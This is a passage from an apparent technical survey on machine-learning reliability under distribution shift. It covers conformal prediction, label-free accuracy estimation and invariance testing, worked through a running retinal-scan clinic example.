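Each known repair replaces exchangeability with other knowledge. For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that importance weights are enough. The method gives each old score a weight $w(x)$ and sets the threshold so that the desired share of the total weight lies at or below it. The new case adds its own weight at a score of infinity, because its correct label is unknown. For the eye-scan classifier with a large sample, weighting turns the developers' column in the table into the clinic's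 column. Only 72% of the weight then lies at 0.3 or below, so the threshold rises to 0.7. Clear scans still get one label and blurred scans get both. Coverage at the clinic is 99%, which is above the target because no scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

The proof requires the exact weights, which Cauchois and colleagues note are hard to obtain for high-dimensional inputs. Even with the right weights, poor overlap between the old and new data makes the sets useless. If only 10 of the developers' 1,000 scans had been blurred, a new blurred scan would have a weight of 90 against a total of 1,000 for the old ones. More than 8% of the combined weight would then lie at infinity. This exceeds the 5% that 95% coverage allows, so the set would have to contain every label.

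Under a pure label shift, a clinic can keep its coverage without knowing any weights if the developers choose a separate threshold for each class, using only cases of that class. If diseased eyes look the same as before, their scores have the same distribution, and the coverage guarantee for diseased eyes holds at any prevalence. The same applies to healthy eyes, so the screening clinic could use the developers' two thresholds unchanged.

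Cauchois and colleagues need neither weights nor a particular type of shift. They assume only that the new distribution lies within a stated distance $\rho$ of the old one, and choose a threshold that works for every distribution in that range. One of their distances is half the average of $(w-1)^2$, where $w$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old. For this distance, they show that if a threshold covers a share $\beta$ of the old cases, its coverage after the shift can't be lower than

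$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

At the eye clinic every weight differs from 1 by 0.8, so $\rho$ is 0.32. The ordinary threshold covers 80% of the developers' scans. A shift of this size could reduce that to 48% in the worst case, though the clinic's actual coverage is 72%. To guarantee 75%, the developers need a threshold that covers 94% of their own scans. That threshold is again 0.7, which gives every blurred scan two labels. With a finite sample, the guaranteed coverage is lower by an amount proportional to $1/n$.

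Choosing $\rho$ is difficult. If it is too small, the guarantee may not hold, and if it is too large, the sets contain too many labels to be useful. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible value from variation within the existing data, using a method they call heuristic. Assuming that $\rho$ is zero is hardly safer. Cauchois and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues, who collected new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models lost between 3% and 15% in accuracy on one new test set and more than 11% on the other.

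If the correct label arrives soon after each prediction, the clinic can adjust the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021. Let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate that the method aims for at step $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the set at that step missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. After a miss, the target becomes stricter and the sets grow. After a success, they shrink slightly.

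The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. Over $T$ predictions, $\alpha_t$ changes by $\gamma T$ times the difference between $\alpha$ and the actual miss rate. But $\alpha_t$ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the method returns every label and can't miss, and above 1 it returns an empty set and always misses. With a target of 10%, a starting value of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.01$, the actual miss rate is therefore within $0.91/(0.01\,T)$ of the target, which is 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 patients and 9 points after 1,000.

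This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including one chosen by an adversary, but it is weak because it concerns only the average over time. A method that returned every label for nine patients and an empty set for the tenth would satisfy it. For a disease that takes years to confirm, the labels also arrive too late to be useful.

### Audits with a few new labels

A clinic that can diagnose some of its own scans can use them to calibrate split conformal prediction. The calibration cases and future patients then come from the same distribution again, so the original proof applies, whatever the shift was. The average coverage is correct even with a few dozen labels, but the prediction sets may be too small for unfamiliar scans and too large for the rest.

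To address this, Zhou and colleagues use part of the new labels to train an auxiliary model that predicts whether the original classifier's answer on a given input is right, which is easier than learning to diagnose from scratch. With two classes, they assign the classifier's answer the auxiliary model's estimated probability that it is right, and the other class the remainder. They calibrate the sets on the rest of the new labels, so average coverage holds even if the auxiliary model is poor.

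In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a tumour classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached the 90% coverage target on average, but ordinary conformal sets fell well short of it on images where the classifier was often wrong. The sets that used the auxiliary model covered those images better without becoming much larger overall, while retraining the classifier on the new labels gave needlessly large sets. Zhou and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that the auxiliary model needs enough labels to be accurate.

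### Covering every class without new labels

In medicine, average coverage may be the wrong target, since prediction sets that always omit a rare disease can still have high average coverage. A clinic may want at least 90% coverage for each diagnosis. Returning every label would always achieve this, so the question is how large the sets have to be. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, assuming labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new data, and allowing any shift in both inputs and labels.

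A simplified version of the argument uses 100 new scans. Ten are plainly severe, 70 are plainly healthy, and the remaining 20 look unfamiliar, so the old labels aren't a reliable guide to them. Those 20 could all be healthy or all be severe. The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases, so a method without new labels has to return the same sets in both.

- If the 20 are severe, there are 30 severe eyes, and 90% coverage means putting "severe" in the sets of at least 27 of them.
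- If the 20 are healthy, there are 90 healthy eyes, and the method has to put "healthy" in the sets of at least 81 of them.

The method has to return at least 27 + 81 = 108 labels to be safe in both worlds. Someone who knew which world was real could return only 90. The extra labels all go to the unfamiliar scans, and more unlabelled scans would not reduce their share. Han and colleagues prove that any method without new labels has to return extra labels in this way, even if it makes random choices.

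The result applies when nothing restricts how the labels may have changed. Methods without labels may still work on some real shifts. If the clinic has good reason to assume a covariate shift, a label shift or a limited distance between the distributions, that assumption rules out some of the possible changes, and guarantees become available again. But the unlabelled data can't show whether the assumption holds, so the clinic has to justify it from what it knows about its patients and equipment.

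Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels would do instead. For two classes, 90% coverage of each and 95% certainty that both coverage guarantees hold, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled cases per class before it can exclude any label. At the screening clinic, where one patient in ten is diseased, finding 42 diseased patients means diagnosing about 420. Getting close to the smallest valid thresholds takes more labels. The number needed per class grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many, and it grows slowly with the number of classes. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can do substantially better.

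## Estimating accuracy when the new data have no labels

The clinic with the old camera may want to know how often the classifier is right on its scans before doctors have confirmed any diagnoses. In the earlier example, importance weighting correctly estimated this accuracy as 72%, but only because the shift was a covariate shift and the developers had plenty of blurred scans. Most other methods start from the classifier's outputs on the new scans. They still need an assumption about the missing labels, and that assumption is the main difference between them.

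### Two worlds with the same scans

A short argument shows that some assumption is unavoidable.

1. A method without new labels has only the classifier, the developers' labelled data and the clinic's unlabelled scans to work from.
2. In one possible world, the correct label of every clinic scan is the one the classifier gives it, so its accuracy is 100%.
3. In another possible world, the correct label of every clinic scan is a different one, so its accuracy is 0%.
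4. The classifier, the developers' data and the scans are identical in both worlds, so the method gives the same estimate in both.
5. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 points in each world, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them.

The argument works for any classifier and any number of scans. Dismissing the second world as absurd because the clinic's scans look much like ones the classifier gets right assumes that similar scans have similar diagnoses. This assumption about labels is often reasonable, and it rules out many worlds. Under covariate shift, the developers can use their labels to determine how often the classifier is right on each kind of scan they have, which leaves only worlds where its accuracy at the clinic is 72%. If a fifth of the clinic's scans came from a new kind of camera and accuracy on the rest was 72%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from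 58% to 78%, because the developers' labels would give no information about that fifth.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the evidence, meaning labeled training data and unlabeled new data, determines the accuracy of every classifier if and only if it determines $P(y\mid x)$ on the new data. Accuracy follows directly once $P(y\mid x)$ is known. If the evidence doesn't determine $P(y\mid x)$, at least two versions of it fit the evidence and differ on some inputs. A classifier could then give each of those inputs a label that is more probable under the first version than under the second. Its accuracy would be higher if the first version were true, and the evidence can't show which one is. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

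### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, so a mean of 0.72 on the clinic's scans gives an estimate of 72%. This works for the version that gives 0.9 on clear scans and 0.7 on blurred ones, but the version that always gives 0.8 incorrectly yields an estimate of 80%.

Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for miscalibration that is visible on the old data. It estimates accuracy on the new data by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on the old data. Suppose a version of the model gives confidences of 0.95 on clear scans and 0.75 on blurred ones, both 5 points too high. Its average confidence falls from 0.85 on the developers' scans to 0.77 on the clinic's. Its accuracy on the developers' scans is 0.80, so the estimate for the clinic is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72, which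 is correct. Average confidence alone would have given 0.77.

Garg and colleagues' own method is average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of new cases above the threshold. Suppose ten old cases have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and the classifier gets two of them wrong. Two cases must lie below the threshold, so it falls between 0.60 and 0.70. These need not be the two cases the classifier got wrong, because the method matches only the number of errors. If ten new cases have confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83, 0.78, 0.73, 0.59, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51, six lie above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

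The other two estimators give different answers for the same ten cases.

| Estimator | Estimated accuracy | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74% | Average confidence equals accuracy on the new data |
| Difference of confidences | 71% | The gap between confidence and accuracy is the same on old and new data |
| Average thresholded confidence | 60% | The share of new cases below the threshold equals the new error rate |

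In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested estimators on 18 collections of shifted images. On average, ATC's estimates were off by 8.5 points, compared with 12.3 for average confidence and 12.7 for difference of confidences. On handwritten digits, however, ATC was off by 10.3 points and average confidence by only 2.0. In four datasets designed to test unfamiliar subtypes of each class, such as new breeds of dog, ATC's average error was 10.4 points on natural shifts and 5.9 on artificial corruptions.

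### Agreement between separately trained models

Another estimator needs no confidences. The developers train the same network twice from different random starting points, run both copies on the new data, and use how often they disagree as the estimated error rate. Jiang and colleagues gave a condition under which this is exactly right on average. Let $q_k$ be the share of training runs that give label $k$ to an input. Two independent runs disagree on that input with probability $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. Suppose the shares are calibrated, so that among inputs with these shares, label $k$ is correct a fraction $q_k$ of the time. A single run then errs with probability

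$$\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)=1-\sum_k q_k^2,$$

which is the same number. The assumption is therefore calibration again, this time of the votes of many training runs.

Using the disagreement rate between two models to estimate their error rate overstates accuracy when the models share more than half of their errors. With two classes, the models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of 28% and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the scans, they disagree on $2(0.28-b)$ of them. This equals 28% only if $b$ is 14%, which is half of each model's errors. If both models have learned to read the old camera's glare as disease, $b$ might be 24%. They would then disagree on 8% of the scans, and the estimated accuracy would be 92%, when the true accuracy is 72%. If they shared every error, the estimate would be 100%.

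Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, point out that models that share training data, architecture and learning procedure are likely to make correlated errors under shift. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the estimator based on disagreement between models had the largest average error, 14.9 points, and was off by about 30 points on one set of photographs with 200 classes.

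Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that models with higher accuracy on the original test sets also had higher accuracy on the new ones. Each percentage point gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. In 2021, Miller and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line". They plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original data, using a scale that stretches the ends near 0% and 100%. The points lay close to a straight line for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and for photographs from wildlife cameras.

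Finding the line that relates accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data requires labels for the new data, but Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 a way to estimate it without them. They found that wherever accuracy followed such a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks also followed a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can measure agreement without labels and use its line to predict accuracy. If pairs that agree on 80% of the old cases agree on 72% of the new ones, then a network with 80% accuracy on the old cases has a predicted accuracy of 72% on the new ones.

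Researchers observed both patterns on particular datasets, and both have exceptions. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between accuracy on old and new data for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tumour slides from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues later described datasets on which models with better accuracy on old data did worse on new data. The match between the two lines also seems to be specific to neural networks. Without labels, a clinic can check whether agreement follows a line on its own scans, but not whether accuracy follows the same line.

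### Bounds from the largest disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg took a more cautious approach in 2023. Instead of hoping that another model errs independently, they train one to disagree with the classifier as much as it can. Suppose the same rule $y^*$ gives the correct labels in both places. The classifier's error rate is then its rate of disagreement with $y^*$, so

$$\epsilon_T(h)=\epsilon_S(h)+\bigl[\epsilon_T(h,y^*)-\epsilon_S(h,y^*)\bigr],$$

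where $\epsilon(h,h')$ is how often $h$ and $h'$ disagree. The term in brackets is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the value for a critic, a model trained to agree with the classifier on the old inputs and to disagree with it on the new ones. The result is an upper bound on the error if the critic's term is at least as large as the true one. The bound doesn't require $y^*$ to resemble the critic, only that the truth is no worse for the classifier than the critic is.

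This bound is usually tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers, but it is still pessimistic. In the eye-scan example, the critic can reverse the answer on every blurred scan, so the bound on the error is again 60%, although the true error is 28%. Allowing for sampling error at the 99% confidence level adds another 10.7 percentage points if each folder has 1,000 scans.

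Mishra and Liu (2025) try to reduce this pessimism in *ODD*. Where old and new inputs overlap, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the classifier, and it tends to disagree more than necessary. They use a domain classifier to find new inputs that resemble old ones, and they give disagreement on those inputs less weight. They tested the method on ten image benchmarks and one set of online comments. The table shows results for classifiers trained without techniques that hide the difference between old and new inputs.

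| Method | Average error of the estimate | Estimates that did not exceed the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 16% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Disagreement bound | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Overlap-aware disagreement bound | 11.9 points | 93% |

ATC was closest on average, but it overstated accuracy in about seven cases out of ten. A clinic that wants a safe lower limit on accuracy would do better with one of the bounds. However, the overlap-aware bound failed in 7% of cases, whereas a 99% bound should fail in only 1% if its assumptions are true.

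One of those assumptions is that the classifier makes no more errors on the shared inputs in the new data than in the old. The eye clinic's data violate it. Clear and blurred scans are both common in both folders, so under the strict definition of overlap, no inputs remain on which the critic can disagree with the classifier, and the bound on the error is 20%. The true error is 28% because the clinic has more of the harder shared inputs. In their experiments, Mishra and Liu reduce this problem by using the domain classifier's probability as a gradual weight.

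The critic can also miss mistakes that are built into the classifier's features. Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, like Mishra and Liu's, restrict the critic to linear functions of the network's internal features or logits. If glare and disease produce the same features, no such critic can agree with the classifier on diseased eyes and disagree on glare. Results for networks trained to make the two domains look alike suggest this risk. For these networks, even the original bound was valid in only 75% of cases, and the overlap-aware bound in 73%.

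### Using the mix of predicted classes

A classifier applied to unfamiliar data often gives too many inputs the same label. Suppose a clinic knows that half of its patients have a disease, but the classifier flags only 20% of their scans. It must be wrong on at least 30% of them. Average confidence can't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on which labels the classifier assigns.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare 12 label-free scores, some of which combine confidence with how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. The best is the nuclear norm. It puts the class probabilities for $n$ inputs and $k$ classes into an $n\times k$ matrix $P$, adds up the matrix's singular values (which measure how much the rows vary in independent directions), and rescales:

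$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

With two classes, the score is 1 if the classifier is certain of every answer and gives each label half the time. It falls to 0.71 if the classifier is certain but always gives the same label, and to 0.5 if it gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every input.

Deng and colleagues measured how closely each score followed true accuracy across many shifted versions of image datasets, mostly with artificial corruptions. The average $R^2$, which is 1 when a plot of accuracy against the score is exactly a straight line, was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. For one modern network on corrupted ImageNet images, it was 0.967 for the nuclear norm but only 0.409 for ATC. The nuclear norm doesn't estimate accuracy directly, so developers have to fit a line to shifted data that already have labels, then assume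 that the new data lie on the same line. Several real shifts lay close to lines fitted on corruptions.

The same scores can rank different models on one unlabelled dataset. For 45 models tested on tumour slides from a new hospital, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.772 for the nuclear norm and only 0.111 for ATC. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, ATC did better, with a correlation of 0.994 against 0.939 for the nuclear norm.

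Scores that reward an even spread of predictions are less reliable when the true classes are uneven. At the screening clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, a perfect and fully confident classifier has a nuclear norm of 0.89 instead of 1. Deng and colleagues found that the combined scores became unreliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one, while average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked accuracy.

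Zang and colleagues use known class proportions more directly. Their method matches the classifier's output probabilities to labels in the same proportions as in training, keeping the total distance between them as small as possible, and uses the average distance as the estimated error rate. A second version counts the matches whose distance exceeds a threshold fitted on old data, much as ATC applies a threshold to confidence. They trained eight radar detectors, each on a single recording of the sea about a minute long, and tested each on 70 other recordings. To keep the many easy recordings from dominating, they averaged the estimation errors within bands of true error rate and then across bands. With two classes, the resulting error was 32 percentage points for average confidence, 27 for ATC, and 3.8 and 2.2 for the two new versions. With five classes, the new versions' errors rose to 9.5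 and 6.2 points, and ATC's to more than 31.

Average confidence and ATC did worst on the recordings where the detectors failed most often, which is when an operator most needs a warning. But the new methods assume that the class proportions have not changed. If the screening clinic used them with the developers' balanced proportions, they would estimate a 40% error rate for a perfect classifier, because they would have to assign four-fifths of the disease labels to healthy eyes.

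### Help from a foundation model

Li and colleagues bring in a second model with different training, to reduce the chance of shared mistakes. They use CLIP, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) that learned from images paired with text. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a temperature for CLIP's probabilities that makes them as similar as possible to the classifier's on the new images.
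2. Mix the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score how well the classifier's own probabilities match the mixture, and apply a threshold fitted on old data, as in ATC.

On the 18 image collections, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for the best existing method. It had the lowest error on six of the 18. The outside model, CLIP, explains only part of this result, since replacing its output with random probabilities raised the average error only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an average error of 10.3 points.

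An outside model helps only where its mistakes differ from the classifier's. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the web, which may include few retinal scans, so it could do no better than chance on them. The same glare that misleads the classifier could also mislead CLIP. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the reference model.

### Estimating more than accuracy

A screening clinic may care more about sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the classifier flags. Calibrated probabilities can give an estimate of this too. Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, the classifier flags 260, of whom 80 have the disease, and misses 20 others who have it. If it gave each flagged patient a disease probability of 80/260 and each of the others 20/740, the probabilities would add up to 80 detected cases and 20 missed ones, for an estimated sensitivity of 80%.

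The version that always has confidence 0.8 gives flagged patients a 0.8 probability of being a case and the others 0.2. It therefore estimates 208 detected cases and 148 missed cases, for a sensitivity of 58%. Its accuracy estimate of 80% is still exactly right.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for estimating a model's performance on unlabelled data. Ordinary calibration applies one correction to all classes, but classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. MOVAL fits a separate correction for each class, so that its estimate for that class matches the true performance on labelled old data. It also combines several confidence scores. It can estimate sensitivity, precision and F1 as well as accuracy, and it works for segmentation,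 where a model labels every pixel of an image.

The researchers tested MOVAL on six tasks with natural and medical images, in 6,572 test settings. They report that it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation, compared with earlier methods. These reductions are relative, so the remaining error in points depends on the task. MOVAL is mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. It would not help in the example above, because 0.8 is correct for both classes on the developers' balanced data and the class-specific corrections would change nothing.

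### What 200 labels are worth

Suppose the clinic with the old camera picks 200 of its scans at random, has doctors confirm the diagnoses, and finds that the classifier is right on 144 of them, or 72%. Hoeffding's margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/400}$, or 9.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 62% to 82%. The approximation from the standard deviation gives a margin of $2\sqrt{0.72\times0.28/200}$, or 6.3 points, and an interval of 66% to 78%. Both intervals include 75%, so the clinic can't tell whether the classifier meets a contract that requires 75% accuracy. If the classifier had been right on only 120 scans, even the wider interval would end below 70%, and the clinic could reject the classifier.

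To compare this with the label-free methods, we need the average size of the error instead of a 95% margin. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 72%, it is about 2.5 points. On the image collections, it was 8.5 points for ATC and 6.5 for the method that uses CLIP. About 30 random labels would match the CLIP method. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, however, one variant of ATC was off by only 1.5 points on average, which would take about 570 labels to match. The clinic can't tell from unlabelled scans which of these cases its own shift resembles. The margin for 200 labels holds for any shift, as long as the scans are a random sample of those the classifier will meet and the diagnoses are correct.

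The clinic can also combine the confidence scores with the labels. It takes the average confidence over all its scans and adds the average of (outcome − confidence) over the labelled ones, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the version that always gives 0.8, the estimate is 0.80 + (0.72 − 0.80) = 0.72. The correction removes any bias in the confidence, and if confidence predicts the outcome well, the estimate is more precise than one from the labelled scans alone. For the version that gives 0.9 and 0.7, the gain is negligible, because most of the uncertainty is about which blurred scans it gets wrong.

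Two hundred labels give a less precise estimate when the contract concerns a rare class. At the screening clinic, about 20 of the 200 labeled patients would have the disease, so Hoeffding's margin for sensitivity would be 30 points. Reducing the margin to 9.6 points takes 200 diseased patients, which means diagnosing about 2,000 people.

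## Testing whether irrelevant changes alter the prediction

The clinic can also alter its scans and check whether the classifier's predictions change. Tilting a photograph of a retina by five degrees doesn't change whether the eye is diseased. If the classifier labels the original "diseased" and the tilted copy "healthy", one of those labels is wrong. The clinic can detect this error without a diagnosis, though it can't tell which label is wrong.

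### What an invariance test measures

An invariance test needs a predictor $f$, some inputs, and a set of transformations that preserve the correct label. The tester applies the transformations and records how often the prediction changes:

$$v=\Pr\bigl(f(T(x))\neq f(x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is a random input and $T$ a random transformation from the set. If the clinic tilts 1,000 scans and 60 answers change, the violation rate $v$ is 6%.

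This rate puts a lower limit on the classifier's errors. Wherever the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so $v$ can't exceed the error rate on the originals plus the error rate on the copies. Those two error rates must therefore average at least 3% on the clinic's 1,000 scans. The rate sets no upper limit, because a classifier can make the same mistake on a scan and its copy. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports many such stable mistakes in models for retinal images, so how well stability predicts correctness is a separate question.

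Several related properties are easy to confuse with invariance.

| Property | What the tester measures | Needs correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often $f(x)=y$ | Yes |
| Invariance | How often $f(T(x))=f(x)$ | No |
| Equivariance | How often $f(T(x))=T'(f(x))$, where $T'$ is the matching change to the output | No |
| Corruption robustness | How often $f(c(x))=y$, averaged over corruptions $c$ | Yes |
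| Adversarial robustness | How often $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every change $\delta$ up to a set size | Yes |

Equivariance matters when the output should move with the input. If a program outlines the damaged part of a retina, tilting the scan by five degrees should tilt the outline by the same amount.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness, the average accuracy on degraded inputs, from the stability of predictions under small changes. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 clean scans, and noise turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Its accuracy on the noisy scans is still 80%, but its violation rate, the share of predictions that change, is 20%.

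An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a predictor fail. Researchers usually keep the alteration small enough that a person would still give the input its original label, then search within that limit for the most damaging alteration. It can cause far more errors than a random one. If the prediction for each scan changes at exactly one of ten tilt angles, random tilts change 10% of predictions on average, while an attacker who chooses the angle for each scan can change all of them.

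### Deciding which changes are irrelevant

Calculating $v$ is easy, but the tester also has to justify assuming that the transformations preserve the label. Turning a retinal scan upside down doesn't change the diagnosis, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. A ten-degree rotation preserves the label of either image. Whether a transformation preserves the label also depends on the task. Mirroring a scan of a right eye makes it look like a left eye, which changes the label if the task is to identify which eye was scanned, but not if it is to detect disease.

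Testers can sometimes use physics to justify treating a change as irrelevant, as when they know how exposure time changes the brightness of a photograph. They can sometimes use a symmetry in the task. If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A, so their order shouldn't matter. Testers can also ask people whether a change alters the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had several people label each altered image of a digit, and counted the label as changed only if at least about 70% of them agreed on the same new digit.

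Replacing these judgments with a rule that any sufficiently small change is irrelevant would require a suitable measure of size. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the whole classification task. The measure would have to place every input closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. Anyone with such a measure and one labelled example of each class could classify every new input perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

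### Counterfactual invariance

Some irrelevant changes are impossible to apply to an existing input. The clinic can tilt a stored scan, but it can't go back and photograph last year's patients with another camera. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use a causal model to define invariance in such cases. Let $Z$ be the factor that shouldn't matter, such as the camera, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have occurred if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had been the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

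$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z',$$

except perhaps in cases with total probability zero. Each patient's record contains only one of these inputs, so nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

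Disease changes how a scan looks, so in the eye clinic the label causes the input. Suppose 60% of patients at a hospital with an old camera have the disease, and 20% at a hospital with a new one do. A classifier that ignores the camera and flags 80% of diseased eyes and 20% of healthy ones will flag 56% of the old camera's scans and 32% of the new camera's. An auditor who required equal rates would wrongly reject this classifier. The auditor should instead compare the two cameras' rates among diseased eyes, and separately among healthy eyes. The prediction $f(X)$ must be independent of the camera $Z$ given the disease status $Y$.

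Now suppose a website uses the text of a product review, $X$, to predict whether readers will vote it helpful. The text causes the label, because readers vote after reading it. The website's operators want the prediction $f(X)$ to ignore $Z$, whether the review is positive or negative. Suppose also that people who buy books write more positive reviews and vote more generously. An invariant predictor should then give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews overall, so $f(X)$ must be independent of $Z$.

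Comparing predictions only among reviews that readers voted helpful would be misleading. A badly written review in that group probably got its votes because it was about a book, and book reviews tend to be positive. Bad writing and a positive tone therefore go together within the group, so even a predictor that judged only the writing would seem to depend on tone. But if the association between tone and votes came from how someone selected the reviews, it could be right to compare predictions separately among reviews voted helpful and those that weren't.

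A predictor can show the right pattern and still not be invariant for every input. To test whether the patterns help in practice, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on Amazon reviews and penalised departures from one pattern or the other. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless marker to common words such as "the", so that it correlated with the star rating, and then reversed the marker. With the penalty that matched the causal structure, only 1.4% of predictions changed. The best result for the other penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. In an experiment that swapped positive and negative adjectives, a model trained with the wrong penalty was more sensitive to the swap than one trained with no penalty.

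Counterfactual invariance is also connected to performance under distribution shift. Suppose the two hospitals swap cameras. This changes the association between camera and disease, but not the causal relations or the overall frequency of disease. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the label causes the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss before such a shift still has the lowest expected loss among invariant predictors after it. The proof needs further assumptions when the input causes the label.

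A predictor that isn't invariant may still do better than an invariant one. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that ignores everything that tone influences couldn't use length or detail to predict helpfulness.

### How testers build the tests

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. In metamorphic testing, they check a relation between outputs instead. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 20 degrees can still check that a program returns the same value for 20 and 160 degrees.

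*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to language software. CheckList is a method and tool for writing large numbers of tests from templates. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline. A directional test makes a change that should push the prediction one way. For example, adding "You are lame" to such a message should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs a correct label for the original message.

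The table gives failure rates for three commercial sentiment services, tested in November 2019, and for two research models of the same period.

| Change to the message | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
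| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Add a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

These systems are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Failure rates varied widely between systems and tests. BERT never failed the directional test in the last row, but it changed its prediction for one message in nine when the only difference was a random link or user name. The team behind one of the commercial services also used CheckList to find new faults in a model it had already tested extensively.

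For images, Hendrycks and Dietterich built two benchmarks from the ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity, and measures accuracy. ImageNet-P measures stability. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which the picture might slide sideways by one pixel at a time. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

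$$\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 whenever two successive frames get different predictions. A classifier that changes its answer twice in a sequence of 31 frames has a flip probability of 2/30, or about 7%. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, the benchmark compares each frame with the clean photograph.

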